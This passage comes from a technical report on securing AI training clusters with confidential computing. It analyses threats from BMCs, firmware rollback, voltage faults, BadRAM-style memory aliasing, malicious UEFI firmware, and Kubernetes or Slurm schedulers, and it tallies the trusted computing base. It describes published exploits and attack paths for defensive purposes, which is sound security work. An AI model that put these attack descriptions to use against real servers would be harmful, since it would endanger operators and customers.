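| Retimer | Cleans up and resends fast signals that weaken across a large board |
| Power controller | Sets the voltage that a chip receives |
| Memory-module configuration chip | Tells the CPU the module's size and speed |

The BMC communicates with the GPUs, network cards and power supplies over a management bus. According to Moore, the bus does not authenticate the devices on it, and the BMC's code for reading their replies contains memory errors. An attacker who controlled a network card, perhaps through a firmware flaw like those in ConnectX, might therefore reach the BMC from inside the server.

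### The BMC in NVIDIA's threat model

Nertney and Mandakolathur call the BMC's access "extremely powerful" and warn that it could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. A confidential GPU therefore limits the BMC to basic health information.

In the threat model of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an attacker can use the BMC to change the GPU's settings. The attacker can also replace the GPU's stored firmware, move GPUs between VMs or remove them from the server. The attacks NVIDIA promises to stop include installing old firmware.

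These protections cover only the GPU. The BMC can still update the CPU's start-up firmware and control the server's power, so the customer also depends on defenses from Intel or AMD.

### How attackers capture BMCs

The best-documented case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software, which many server makers use in their BMCs. An attacker could gain full administrative access without a password by sending a web request with a false header that made the BMC treat the request as coming from its own host. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives the disclosure date as 11 March 2025 and the severity as 10, the maximum.

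The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active exploitation. Its alert does not name the attackers or victims. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the vendor's fixes or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

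Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes to stop attackers from installing their own BMC firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. The BMC checked a signature over the parts of an update listed in a table, but the table came from the update itself, so an attacker could change what the BMC checked. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes a bypass of the first fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards (CVE-2025-6198). *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes a bypass of the second round of fixes, and Supermicro released a third round in January 2026.

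Supermicro lists more than 100 boards affected by the last pair of flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, and knows of no malicious use. An attacker first needs administrative access to the BMC, but attackers can sometimes get it without a password, as with the AMI flaw. The Supermicro flaws would then let them keep their foothold even if the server's operating system is reinstalled or its disks are replaced, because neither changes the BMC's flash.

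A hardware root of trust did not prevent the Supermicro attacks. Ivanov found that the root of trust on the X13SEM-F board checked only the BMC's bootloader at start-up, so his modified Linux kernel still ran. The latest fix blocks the attack, but on that board the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Moore presented 123 confirmed findings in BMC firmware and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. He relied heavily on language models, which processed 38 billion tokens in one month of the work. TechSpot names HPE, Supermicro, Huawei, Lenovo and Dell among the vendors with newly discovered flaws. *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026), published by Moore's company runZero, also lists the open-source OpenBMC.

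Moore found 83,659 BMCs on the public internet. Of the 40,634 devices that answered IPMI, an old management protocol, 59.4% gave anyone who supplied a valid username a password hash, which an attacker could use to try to guess the password offline. Researchers published this weakness in 2013, but it remains because the protocol requires devices to send the hash. These figures apply more to ordinary servers, since a well-run AI cluster keeps its BMCs on a private network, but they are still a reason to plan for a compromised BMC.

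### Old firmware with a valid signature

An attacker who can't forge NVIDIA's signature could perform a rollback by installing an old version of the GPU's firmware that NVIDIA signed before discovering a flaw in it. The GPU's start-up checks may accept the old version because its signature is genuine, unless the GPU also enforces a minimum version.

Attestation reveals the firmware version, and the verifier uses that version to look up NVIDIA's reference values. Old firmware could therefore match its own old values and pass, unless NVIDIA has revoked them. To prevent this, the customer should set a minimum version and raise it after each security fix.

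AMD makes this easier for its CPUs by listing in its security bulletin the version numbers that a customer should expect in an attestation report (AMD, 2026). A verifier can refuse to release keys to a server that reports a lower number.

The customer usually can't check the BMC's version in this way, because the CPU's and GPU's reports don't cover it. Ivanov downgraded the BMC on the X13SEM-F from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. The January 2026 fixes block such downgrades, although Supermicro kept the same signing key. A version number from the BMC itself is also poor evidence. In 2021, researchers found malware called iLOBleed on HPE's iLO 4 that faked updates and stayed in place.

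### Resets and swapped GPUs

An attacker who controls a BMC can reset a GPU in the middle of a training run. The GPU's firmware then erases the GPU's memory and keys, so the attacker can't read them, but the customer loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

Large training runs fail often enough that operators automate recovery. A recovery script that skipped attestation could send weights to a GPU with old firmware or with confidential mode turned off, so the customer's software has to check every GPU again after a restart, before it sends any secrets.

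An attacker could also use the interruption to substitute another GPU. Attestation would show a different device identity, but a verifier that checks only whether the GPU is genuine and up to date would accept the replacement. The swap is harmless if the new GPU has not been physically modified. A customer worried about such modification can record each GPU's identity at the start of the run and reject any replacement.

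### Voltage, clocks and power readings

Chips produce errors when their voltage is too low or their clock is too fast. An error at the right moment may cause a processor to skip a security check or produce a wrong result that reveals part of a key. Researchers have used voltage faults to extract keys from Intel's older SGX enclaves and to run their own code on AMD's security processor. A less precise fault could silently corrupt the calculations in a training run.

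Whether a captured BMC could do this to a confidential GPU depends on how much control the board gives it over the power controllers. Eclypsium says attackers who exploited the AMI flaw could send over-voltage commands that destroy hardware. That shows some BMCs can change voltages, but destroying a chip takes much less precision than causing a useful fault.

Encryption doesn't prevent a voltage fault, because the fault happens inside the chip, where the data is in plaintext. Attestation probably wouldn't reveal it either. The GPU's report covers firmware and selected settings, and a power controller on the board can change the voltage after the GPU has signed the report. The best defenses are sensors in the chip that detect abnormal voltage, and limits in the power controller that the BMC can't override. A customer could ask the server's maker about both.

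NVIDIA promises to stop software attacks but not sophisticated physical ones. A voltage fault triggered through a compromised BMC could count as either, because the fault acts physically on the chip but the attacker needs only software to cause it.

A BMC can monitor a server's power draw without tampering with the server. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. Power and temperature readings are much coarser, but power readings might still reveal when a job is running and roughly how long each training step takes.

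### False memory sizes

When a server starts, the CPU reads each memory module's size from a small configuration chip on the module. In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham disclosed BadRAM, an attack in which this chip reports more memory than the module has.

The CPU then uses extra addresses that have no memory of their own, each of which maps to the same physical location as a real address. University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* calls these "ghost" memory. The CPU guards the real address of a VM's data, but an attacker can reach the data through the matching ghost address.

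AMD's encryption still hid the contents, but the attacker could save encrypted data and restore it later, returning part of the VM to an earlier state. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker could also change the table that AMD's CPUs use to record which VM owns each page of memory. Eclypsium calls the effect on attestation the most serious, because an attacker could run a compromised VM that still appeared genuine.

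The flaw, CVE-2024-21944, affected third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates it medium, at 5.3, and lists three ways to exploit it: physical access, control of the host's kernel on a machine whose memory modules don't lock their configuration chips, and control of the root of trust for BIOS updates. A compromised BMC might give an attacker that control of the root of trust. It might also be able to change the modules' configuration data directly, since Moore found that HPE's iLO 4 and iLO 5 list a command for permanently changing a module's identity data as available to the lowest level of ordinary user account. If that command can also change the size data, and the BMC doesn't enforce a stricter privilege requirement than the listed one, an attacker could attempt BadRAM without physical access to the server.

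AMD's fix checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. A bit in the CPU's attestation report shows that the check finished and found none, so a customer can refuse to use a server if that bit isn't set. Intel's TDX already had a similar check. A start-up check can't detect hardware that starts misbehaving afterwards, and KU Leuven (2025) later announced Battering RAM, a physical attack that requires access to the motherboard.

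Software alone can falsify memory sizes on some consumer PCs. *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (University of Birmingham, 2026) describes a script that rewrites the configuration chip, restarts the computer and disables its antivirus software. The attack worked because Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA had left the chips unprotected on at least one of their product lines. It broke isolation features in Windows, not AMD's confidential VMs, and Microsoft released mitigations in April 2026. Data centers buy different modules, but an operator should confirm that theirs are locked.

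### Malicious start-up firmware

A server's main CPU first runs the UEFI firmware, often still called the BIOS, which sets up the hardware before the operating system starts. The motherboard's maker supplies this firmware, and the BMC can usually replace it. Intel and AMD place it outside the trusted computing base.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that AMD's processors had relied on UEFI firmware anyway. They first replaced a module in a server's firmware and found that AMD's confidential computing feature, SEV-SNP, still switched on normally. They then looked for ways that malicious UEFI firmware could interfere with AMD's security processor, which prepares the table of page ownership.

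The security processor writes this table to main memory through the CPU's internal network, and the UEFI firmware sets some of that network's routing rules. The researchers used those rules to divert the writes, so the table never received its correct starting contents. As a result, it did not stop the hypervisor from reading and changing a confidential VM's memory. They also forged attestation reports. The attack needed control of the hypervisor and the UEFI firmware, but no physical access.

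They reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates its severity as medium (5.9) and lists a threat only to the VM's integrity, although the researchers could also read the VM's memory. The bulletin mentions some products based on Zen 5, a recent AMD processor design. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also lists a fix for the much older EPYC 7003 series, so servers that predate Zen 5 may also be vulnerable.

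Because the attack can forge attestation reports, a customer can't detect it by comparing a VM's measurements with the expected values. The customer has to require the patched firmware version. The security processor still runs code that AMD signed, so the version it reports is probably accurate even when the VM's measurements are false.

The researchers could not run the same analysis on Intel, because Intel's method of checking the platform's configuration is secret. Their results therefore don't show whether TDX has a similar weakness.

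### Denial of service

An attacker who controls a BMC can always stop a training run. Eclypsium warns that attackers could make a server restart endlessly until operators go to the machine to fix it, and that attacks could spread from one BMC to others on the same management network. iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks on command.

Confidential computing offers no defense against forced restarts, and attestation can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary failure. The customer can limit the damage by saving frequent checkpoints somewhere that the cluster's management network can't reach. Each forced restart also gives a malicious DPU another chance to supply an old checkpoint.

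### Which board parts the customer has to trust

For the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential VM with GPUs, the board's parts fall into place as follows:

| Part | Position | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's security processor and firmware | Inside | It prepares the page table and signs the CPU's reports |
| External root of trust for the GPU | Inside, as a precaution | Outsiders can't confirm how fully the GPU's own checks protect against it |
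| PCIe switches and retimers between CPU and GPU | Outside | The data they carry has authenticated encryption |
| Main BMC and GPU-board controller | Outside conditionally | The GPU must block their access, and the verifier must reject old firmware |
| UEFI firmware | Outside conditionally | The CPU must prevent it from changing memory routes |
| Memory configuration chips | Outside conditionally | The CPU must check for duplicate addresses |
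| Power controllers and programmable logic | Unclear | Attestation doesn't show whether they can cause useful faults |

When a customer rents a bare-metal machine, the customer's own host software is part of the trusted base. An operator could use the BMC to start different software on the machine, watch its console or, on some models, read part of its memory. The BMC is therefore also part of the trusted base, unless the machine encrypts the host's memory and the customer attests the host software before releasing any secrets.

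## Job schedulers, Kubernetes and the services that release keys

In an ordinary cluster, anyone who controls the job scheduler can copy the weights without attacking a chip or breaking any encryption. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for Kubernetes, takes the scheduler out of the trusted computing base for confidentiality and integrity. The customer must instead trust a service that releases keys, the rules it applies and the people who write those rules.

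### What an ordinary scheduler can do

More than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm, according to NVIDIA's *Slurm* page. NVIDIA now owns SchedMD, which develops Slurm. A Slurm controller assigns jobs to machines, called nodes, and a program on each node starts its jobs.

Kubernetes runs containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A pod is one or more containers that run together on a node. The control plane picks a node for each pod and tells an agent on that node to start it. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) points out that the node has no independent authority to refuse.

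An attacker who controls the job scheduler or Kubernetes can choose which machines run a job, including one with confidential mode turned off. They can replace the container image or change the start-up command so that the program uploads the model's weights. They can also make the program load a malicious library by changing its environment variables, which are settings it receives when it starts. They can mount storage that supplies false training data or collects the checkpoints, and they can open a shell in a running job to read its files and memory.

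Encrypting the job's memory doesn't prevent any of this by itself. Suppose the job runs in a confidential VM whose software carries out the scheduler's commands. If an administrator requests a shell through the scheduler, the software opens one inside the VM, where programs can read memory in decrypted form. The administrator can then read the weights, even though the CPU and GPU have worked as designed.

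Red Hat sells a version of Confidential Containers with its OpenShift platform. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells customers not to use the default permissive policy in production, and at least to disable the request that opens a shell. Red Hat had announced a restrictive default for version 1.11. Since the guide gives instructions for installing components from version 1.12 but still includes the warning, customers should check which policy they have.

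### How Confidential Containers limits the control plane

Confidential Containers uses software called Kata Containers to give each pod its own small confidential VM. A program in the VM, the Kata agent, receives the host's requests to start a container, copy a file or run a command, and rejects any that its policy does not allow. Ordinary Kata downloads container images on the host, where the operator can read them. The confidential version downloads and unpacks them inside the VM (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024, *Confidential Containers Self-assessment*).

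The customer can't lock the pod's whole specification, because Kubernetes changes it in normal operation. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, give added environment variables as an example. The developers considered restricting the control plane to predictable operations, but its interface is huge and keeps growing. They also considered logging every request for a verifier to check later. They chose a policy inside the VM that rejects requests by default but allows certain harmless changes.

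The policy reaches the VM through the control plane it is meant to restrict. The customer puts the policy in a configuration file called initdata, along with the key broker's address and certificate, and attaches the file to the pod's specification. According to Red Hat, the VM's attestation covers this file, so any change to it alters the measurement. A malicious control plane can replace the policy, but a properly configured key broker will then refuse to release the keys. For the same reason, a platform team can add the file automatically, as CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) proposes, if the application's owner checks the result through attestation.

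The key broker belongs to Trustee, the project's attestation software. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a VM gets the key to an encrypted model:

1. An agent in the VM contacts the key broker and sends it signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU.
2. The broker forwards the evidence to Trustee's attestation service, which compares it with stored reference values. The service can pass the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's remote verifier.
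3. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the VM a token, and the VM uses the token to request a particular key.
4. The broker fetches the key from its store and sends it to the VM, where the container decrypts the model.

Three policies must be correct for this to work. Confidential Containers' *Policies* lists an agent policy, which limits what the host may ask of the VM, an attestation policy, which sets how evidence is judged, and a resource policy, which sets which workload may have which secret. NVIDIA notes that Trustee by default refuses requests without valid hardware evidence. If any genuine confidential VM can satisfy that check, an attacker can rent one and pass it, so the resource policy must specify the customer's own workload.

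*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) argues that Confidential Containers measures the VM's operating system but not the pod's specification or images, so a verifier can't tell which workload is running. This is true of a VM with a permissive policy. However, if the initdata holds a policy that lists the permitted image hashes, the measurement covers that policy, which restricts the images the VM can run. The verifier still can't tell which permitted image is running, but it can rule out an unapproved program.

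The control plane still determines some settings. NVIDIA warns that environment variables are untrusted unless the customer supplies them as sealed secrets, which contain only a pointer to a secret held by Trustee. Red Hat's June 2026 release doesn't support signatures on these pointers, so a control plane might direct a program to the wrong secret. The release also exposes the password for a private image registry to the worker node. An operator could use that password to download the customer's images but couldn't use it to read encrypted ones.

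The policy check has had flaws. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) reported that a host could write files anywhere in the VM despite the policy. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) described memory-management requests that skipped the check. Openwall (2026) published a flaw in policies made with genpolicy, the project's policy generator, that let a malicious host mount content of its choice over sensitive locations. NVIDIA's reference architecture 1.0 uses Kata 3.29, which is new enough to avoid the April flaw but not the one fixed in Kata 4.0. After each fix, the customer has to remove the old VM image's hash from the reference values so that the image is no longer accepted, as with old GPU firmware.

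### NVIDIA's reference architecture and C8s

NVIDIA released version 1.0 of its reference architecture in May 2026, according to its *Reference Implementations*. The architecture combines Confidential Containers with NVIDIA's software for assigning GPUs and runs each pod in a confidential VM.

C8s, published a month earlier by Confidential.ai, is a design for managed Kubernetes services such as Amazon EKS, Google GKE and Microsoft AKS. The cloud provider runs the control plane there, and the customer can't attest it. C8s also puts each pod in its own confidential VM by default, but customers can choose to put a whole worker node in one.

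| | NVIDIA 1.0 | C8s, pod boundary | C8s, node boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of one confidential VM | One pod | One pod | A worker node and all its pods |
| What separates a customer's pods | The CPU | The CPU | The Linux kernel |
| Where the image check runs | In the pod's VM | In the pod's VM | On the node, before a container starts |
| GPU sharing between pods | No | No | Yes |
| Traffic between pods | The application must protect it | Automatic encryption | Automatic encryption |

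Asad and colleagues recommend the node boundary for customers who run training or inference on dedicated nodes, because it lets pods share GPUs. But it gives weaker protection against the control plane. A plug-in on the node compares each image's hash with a signed list, but the hash doesn't cover the start-up command, so a control plane might start an approved image with a command that copies out the weights. The plug-in also acts only when a container starts, and the paper's table of control-plane attacks leaves out shells opened in running containers. Customers who choose this boundary should ask what prevents the control plane from changing start-up commands or opening such shells.

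In C8s, a certificate service admits a pod to the cluster by checking its attestation and issuing a certificate that lasts for hours. The pod must pass attestation again to renew it, so a pod whose firmware has since been revoked loses its membership when its certificate expires.

The same service releases a key only if the VM measurement and container image are both approved and a rule allows that combination to have that key. In the recommended mode, the customer's own server also checks the attestation and encrypts the key for the pod, so the certificate service handles only ciphertext. In the fallback mode, the certificate service briefly holds the key in plaintext, so an attacker who had taken over the service could copy the key.

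C8s counts privileged operators as untrusted, but an operator attests the certificate service when the cluster is set up and signs the list of approved images. The signer is therefore part of the trusted base, because they could approve a program that leaks the weights. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that some circularity remains on the operator's side and suggest a public log of every past list, which would expose a bad entry but not prevent it.

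Constellation, from Edgeless Systems, runs both the control plane and the worker nodes in confidential VMs. This keeps the cloud provider out of the trusted computing base, but the customer then has to trust the API server, the scheduler and the cluster's database. Customers of managed Kubernetes can't use this design.

### Slurm

Confidential computing for Slurm is at an earlier stage. AI Infra Summit's *Runtime Attested HPC Cluster Reference Architecture for Confidential Computing* (2025) announced a workshop on how a supercomputing cluster could check attestation while running, which suggests the design was still under discussion.

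Slurm's usual containers make software easier to install but don't protect it from the host. On the cluster described in *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026), a command-line job that names no image runs directly on the host. The operators accept this because they partly trust their users, but a company hiding weights from the operator needs protection that doesn't depend on trusting the operator.

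Such a company could rent confidential VMs and run its own Slurm cluster, including the controller, inside them. The controller would be in the trusted base because it can run any command on any node, but the customer would control it and could attest it. The customer would also have to attest each VM before giving it the credentials to join. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a suitable mechanism, in which each VM's disk stays encrypted until the VM passes attestation, and the VM repeats the check about every 72 minutes. If the Slurm credentials were on that disk, an unapproved machine could not read them.

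### What joins the trusted base instead

Removing the scheduler from the trusted computing base adds other services and people to it. Most of them never handle gradients, but each could cause secrets to go to the wrong place.

| Part or role | What a malicious one could do |
|---|---|
| Key broker | Give keys to any machine |
| Verifier | Approve a fake or outdated machine |
| Reference-value store | List a malicious VM image as acceptable |
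| Store behind the key broker | Copy the keys directly |
| Certificate service | Admit an attacker's machine to the job |
| Policy author | Allow shells, unknown images or hostile storage |
| Image builder | Hide code that leaks weights in an approved image |
| Administrators of these services | Any of the above that their access permits |

These services are much smaller than a cluster's control plane, and the customer can run them elsewhere. Confidential Containers advises deploying Trustee in a trusted environment, such as a local server or another confidential VM. A GPU cluster operator who also administers Trustee could change the release policy and collect the keys, so the confidential VMs would protect very little.

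Red Hat's permissive profile for Trustee, meant for development, has a resource policy that allows every request. A customer who used it in production would have a key broker that doesn't check who is requesting keys. Trustee can also keep its keys in HashiCorp Vault, a secrets store. Red Hat says this does not enlarge the trusted base of the attestation components, but it does enlarge the customer's trusted base, because Vault's administrators may be able to read the keys.

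NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the architecture does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, or against malicious images from the model's provider. Signing images stops someone from replacing them in a registry, but a dishonest builder can sign a malicious image. C8s relies on a build system, Kettle, that runs in a confidential VM and links each image to its source code. The customer then depends less on the builder's machine, but someone still has to read the source.

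### A false worker in a large job

Suppose a customer trains a model on 32 servers with eight GPUs each. Each server runs one confidential VM, which acts as one worker. Worker 0 gets the key to an encrypted checkpoint, loads the weights and sends them to the other 31 workers. The scheduler gives each worker its number, the total number of workers and worker 0's network address, usually through environment variables. The workers connect to worker 0, get each other's addresses and start exchanging gradients.

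A malicious scheduler starts its own machine and calls it worker 17. The key broker would not release the checkpoint key to this machine, but if the other workers accept any machine that presents a plausible worker number, worker 0 will send it the weights anyway.

The scheduler could do more damage by assigning its machine the role of worker 0, which could then send altered weights to all the other workers. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a MySQL database, where a suffix determines whether a pod acts as leader or follower. An unprotected part of the control plane could interfere with those roles even if each pod's memory is secure.

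Confidential Containers does not solve this problem by itself. NVIDIA places network connections between applications outside its trust boundary and tells applications to set up their own secure channels. The workers therefore have to check one another, which they could do as follows:

1. Each worker creates a key pair inside its VM and obtains an attestation report that includes a hash of the public key.
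2. A certificate service checks the report, including the GPUs' evidence and the initdata, and issues a certificate for that public key. An attacker who copies the report can't use it without the matching private key.
3. The worker connects to the address it got from the scheduler using TLS, and both ends present certificates. If the scheduler has supplied a false address, the machine there has no valid certificate and the connection fails.
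4. A coordinator that the customer trusts, which could run on worker 0, checks that the certificate belongs to this job and that nobody else has the same worker number. It stops admitting workers at 32 and sends everyone a signed list of members.
5. The workers agree on keys for the gradients over these authenticated connections, and accept gradients only from workers on the list.

An ordinary server fails at step 2 because it can't produce a valid report. A genuine confidential VM running the attacker's software also fails there, because its measurement is wrong. So owning real NVIDIA hardware doesn't help the attacker unless they have stolen an attestation key.

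The hardest false worker to exclude is an extra copy of the customer's own approved VM, because it legitimately passes attestation. The scheduler can't look inside the copy, but might have given it different environment variables or storage. The copy might also be left over from an earlier job. Step 4 deals with extra copies by requiring a job identifier, which the customer can put in the initdata so that attestation covers it. The policy also has to set fixed values for the start-up command and any environment variable that could redirect output.

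C8s provides most of steps 1 to 3. Its defense against a malicious node joining the cluster is that the node can't get a certificate without valid attestation. A C8s certificate shows that a pod runs approved software, but a customer with several jobs in one cluster would still need a check like step 4 to keep those jobs apart.

C8s also encrypts traffic between pods automatically by redirecting their TCP connections. Gradients sent between network cards by RDMA over InfiniBand don't use TCP, so they would bypass that encryption. The training software would have to use the authenticated keys to protect the gradient traffic as well. Checking certificates at start-up would add little security if the job then sent gradients over unprotected connections.

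Other systems already control membership in this way. Contrast, another Edgeless product, issues certificates only to pods whose policy appears in the customer's manifest (Edgeless Systems, *Policies*). NVFlare is software for training a model across several organizations. Its participants check each other's attestation tokens and can refuse to join a job or share models.

NVIDIA's own architecture does not yet support this example. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0 list configurations within a single server, and the notes for version 1.1 add B300 servers but no mode for jobs that span several servers. The architecture also does not support direct transfers between PCIe devices, so a network card cannot read from GPU memory, and gradients for another server would have to take the slow route through the CPU.

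### What the scheduler can still do

The scheduler can always stop a job, because the VM depends on the host to run it. NVIDIA says a platform operator can delete the pod, block its network or refuse to schedule it. The operator can delay a job just as easily, and one slow worker can hold up the other 31 at every training step. NVIDIA suggests running several copies of a service to keep it available, but few customers could afford a second copy of a large training run, so most would have to rely on checkpoints.

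Like a malicious DPU, the scheduler can return a job to an old checkpoint, since it can restart the job with storage that holds the old copy. Asad and colleagues say a compromised control plane can only deny service, but silently returning the job to older weights also affects the integrity of the run. One option is to keep the latest checkpoint's number in the key broker, out of the scheduler's reach.

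The scheduler also chooses where the job runs. It could pick a server that the operator has physically modified, or place an attacker's VM on the same CPU as the customer's, where it can look for leaks through the parts they share. Asad and colleagues leave both attacks out of scope.

Finally, the scheduler has to know how many GPUs the job needs, and it can see when the job starts, fails and ends. If the 32 servers run for 30 days, the operator knows the customer used 184,320 GPU-hours and can estimate from that how much computing went into the model.

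## Counting the trusted base from one GPU to a cluster

An attacker could tamper with any GPU in a 40,000-GPU cluster, but the cluster runs only slightly more kinds of firmware than a single server because most of its machines are identical. Measuring the trusted computing base therefore requires three counts: physical parts, distinct firmware images, and companies that can sign code. An image here means a piece of firmware that its maker updates separately, such as the firmware for one model of network card.

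### Five systems compared

The table below is for a customer who rents confidential VMs and wants to protect a training run's confidentiality and integrity from the operator's software. "Undocumented" means the vendor's public descriptions don't make clear whether the customer has to trust the part. The last column is for a cluster of 556 racks, enough for the 40,000 Rubin GPUs that NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can support. Japan's planned national cluster, with 27,500 GPUs, would need about 382 racks.

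| | One H100 | Eight-GPU Hopper server | Eight-GPU Blackwell server | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 556 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1, trusted | 8, trusted | 8, trusted | 72, trusted | 40,032, trusted |
| CPUs | 1, trusted | 2, trusted | 2, trusted | 36, trusted | 20,016, trusted |
| NVLink switch chips | 0 | 4, trusted | 2, untrusted | 36, undocumented | 20,016, undocumented |
| Network cards for cluster traffic | 1, untrusted | 8, untrusted | 8, untrusted | 144, undocumented | 80,064, undocumented |
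| DPUs | 0 | 0 | 2, untrusted | 18, undocumented | 10,008, undocumented |
| BMCs and GPU-board controllers | 1, untrusted | 2, untrusted | 4, untrusted | 45 to 63, undocumented | 25,020 to 35,028, undocumented |
| Fabric managers | 0 | 1, trusted | 1, trusted | 1, undocumented | 556, undocumented |
| Scheduler | 1, untrusted | 1, untrusted | 1, untrusted | 1, undocumented | 1, undocumented |
| Key broker and verifier | 1 each, trusted | 1 each, trusted | 1 each, trusted | 1 each, trusted | 1 each, trusted |
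| Firmware images in the whole system | Not counted | About 21 | About 21 | About 20 | About 22 |
| Vendor-signed images in the trusted base | 8 | 9 | 8 | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Companies signing trusted code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

Each "untrusted" entry holds only under the conditions given earlier for that part. For example, the Blackwell switches are untrusted only if NVLink encryption also detects altered data, and the BMCs are untrusted only if the verifier rejects old firmware.

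NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* page gives the rack's totals for GPUs, CPUs, network cards and DPUs. It also lists nine NVLink switch trays, and Chu, Patel and Nishball count four switch chips in each in *Vera Rubin* (2026).

NVIDIA gives no total for the BMCs, so the table's figure is an inference. Each of the 18 compute trays has a management module, and according to Chu and colleagues each BlueField-4 has its own BMC. In the older GB200 rack, each switch tray has a BMC separate from the processor that runs NVOS. If the nine new switch trays keep that design, the rack has 45 BMCs. If the new compute trays also keep the second controller found in GB200 compute trays, the total would be 63.

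Most of the rack's parts are undocumented. Aubrey, the NVIDIA marketing director whose article WWT reprinted, says customers can verify the rack's network cards as well as its CPUs and GPUs, and he lists trusted I/O among the rack's protections. Both statements suggest that customers can include the network cards in the trusted base, but he doesn't say they must. The cards' status is clearer on the eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, so the cards handle only data that software in the VM has encrypted.

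The number of physical parts grows in direct proportion to the number of racks. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 18 compute trays for one GB300 rack and 144 for eight.

### Why the number of images levels off

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists the server parts that an operator can update, with 19 rows for the motherboard and seven for the GPU board. One server uses about 20 of the listed firmware images, because some rows are alternatives (power supplies from Delta or LiteOn, and drives from Samsung, Micron or Kioxia), one is an inventory record, and two share one version of the root-of-trust firmware. The firmware for the ConnectX-7 network cards, which appears in Version 24.08.1 of the guide, brings the total to about 21.

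Apart from its GPU board, the Blackwell server is almost the same as the Hopper server. In NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, 18 of the 19 motherboard rows have the same version numbers as on Hopper, and only the inventory record differs. All six images on the GPU board are different. Those six and the BlueField-3 firmware that NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.06.3* adds make seven new images for an operator who adds Blackwell servers to a Hopper cluster, however many servers it buys.

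A rack needs about as many distinct images as a server. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents* covers the GB300 rack, the closest published comparison for Vera Rubin. It lists ten distinct images for the compute trays, eight more for the switch trays and two for the power shelves. The list leaves out drives and a few other small parts, so a full count would be somewhat higher. The rack has nine times as many GPUs as a server, but all 72 run the same firmware.

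A cluster of racks adds only the network that connects them. NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), a list of tested software for its clusters, includes one operating system for InfiniBand switches and another for Ethernet switches, which takes the total to about 22. It also lists 43 pieces of software for GB300 clusters, including Slurm, Kubernetes and monitoring tools, and that number doesn't depend on how many racks the operator has. Four types of system, from the B200 server to the GB300 rack, use the same version of the GPU driver.

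Only some of these images belong to the trusted base, and the trusted base includes images that the server guides don't list separately. For one H100 with an Intel CPU, a reasonable count is eight:

- the CPU's microcode package, which includes MCHECK
- the two loaders for the TDX module
- the TDX module
- the quoting enclave
- the GPU's stored firmware
- the GSP firmware that the driver loads
- the firmware of the external root of trust

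A Hopper server with eight GPUs adds the NVSwitch firmware, bringing the count to nine. On Blackwell, encrypted NVLink removes that firmware from the count. The count excludes the customer's VM, whose kernel, drivers and training program usually come in one image that the customer builds and the CPU attests separately.

### Companies that can sign code

A customer using one H100 relies on code signed by three companies: NVIDIA, Intel, and the publisher of the Linux system in the VM. The number is the same for an eight-GPU server. It could fall to two in a Vera Rubin rack because NVIDIA also makes the CPU. NVIDIA would then sign nearly all the trusted firmware.

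The whole machine has more suppliers. The Hopper guide names Broadcom for PCIe switches and Astera Labs for retimers, as well as the makers of power supplies and drives. A supplier may sign its own firmware or leave that to NVIDIA, and the guide doesn't say who signs each image. These parts are mostly outside a confidential VM's trusted base, so their signers matter less.

NVIDIA's July 2026 updates added a newer Microsoft key to Secure Boot, the feature that checks the host's bootloader on these servers. Microsoft can also use this key to change which bootloaders the host accepts. A confidential VM doesn't trust the host's operating system anyway, but a customer who rents a bare-metal machine might rely on this check.

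A cloud operator can become another signer. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace BlueField-4 with their own network module or a plain ConnectX-9 card. Those companies usually design their own management modules too. Two clouds that advertise a Vera Rubin NVL72 could therefore run different firmware on those parts, and NVIDIA might have no reference values for the operators' versions. If the customer has to trust any of that firmware, the operator is back in the trusted base as a third signer.

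### File sizes and lines of code

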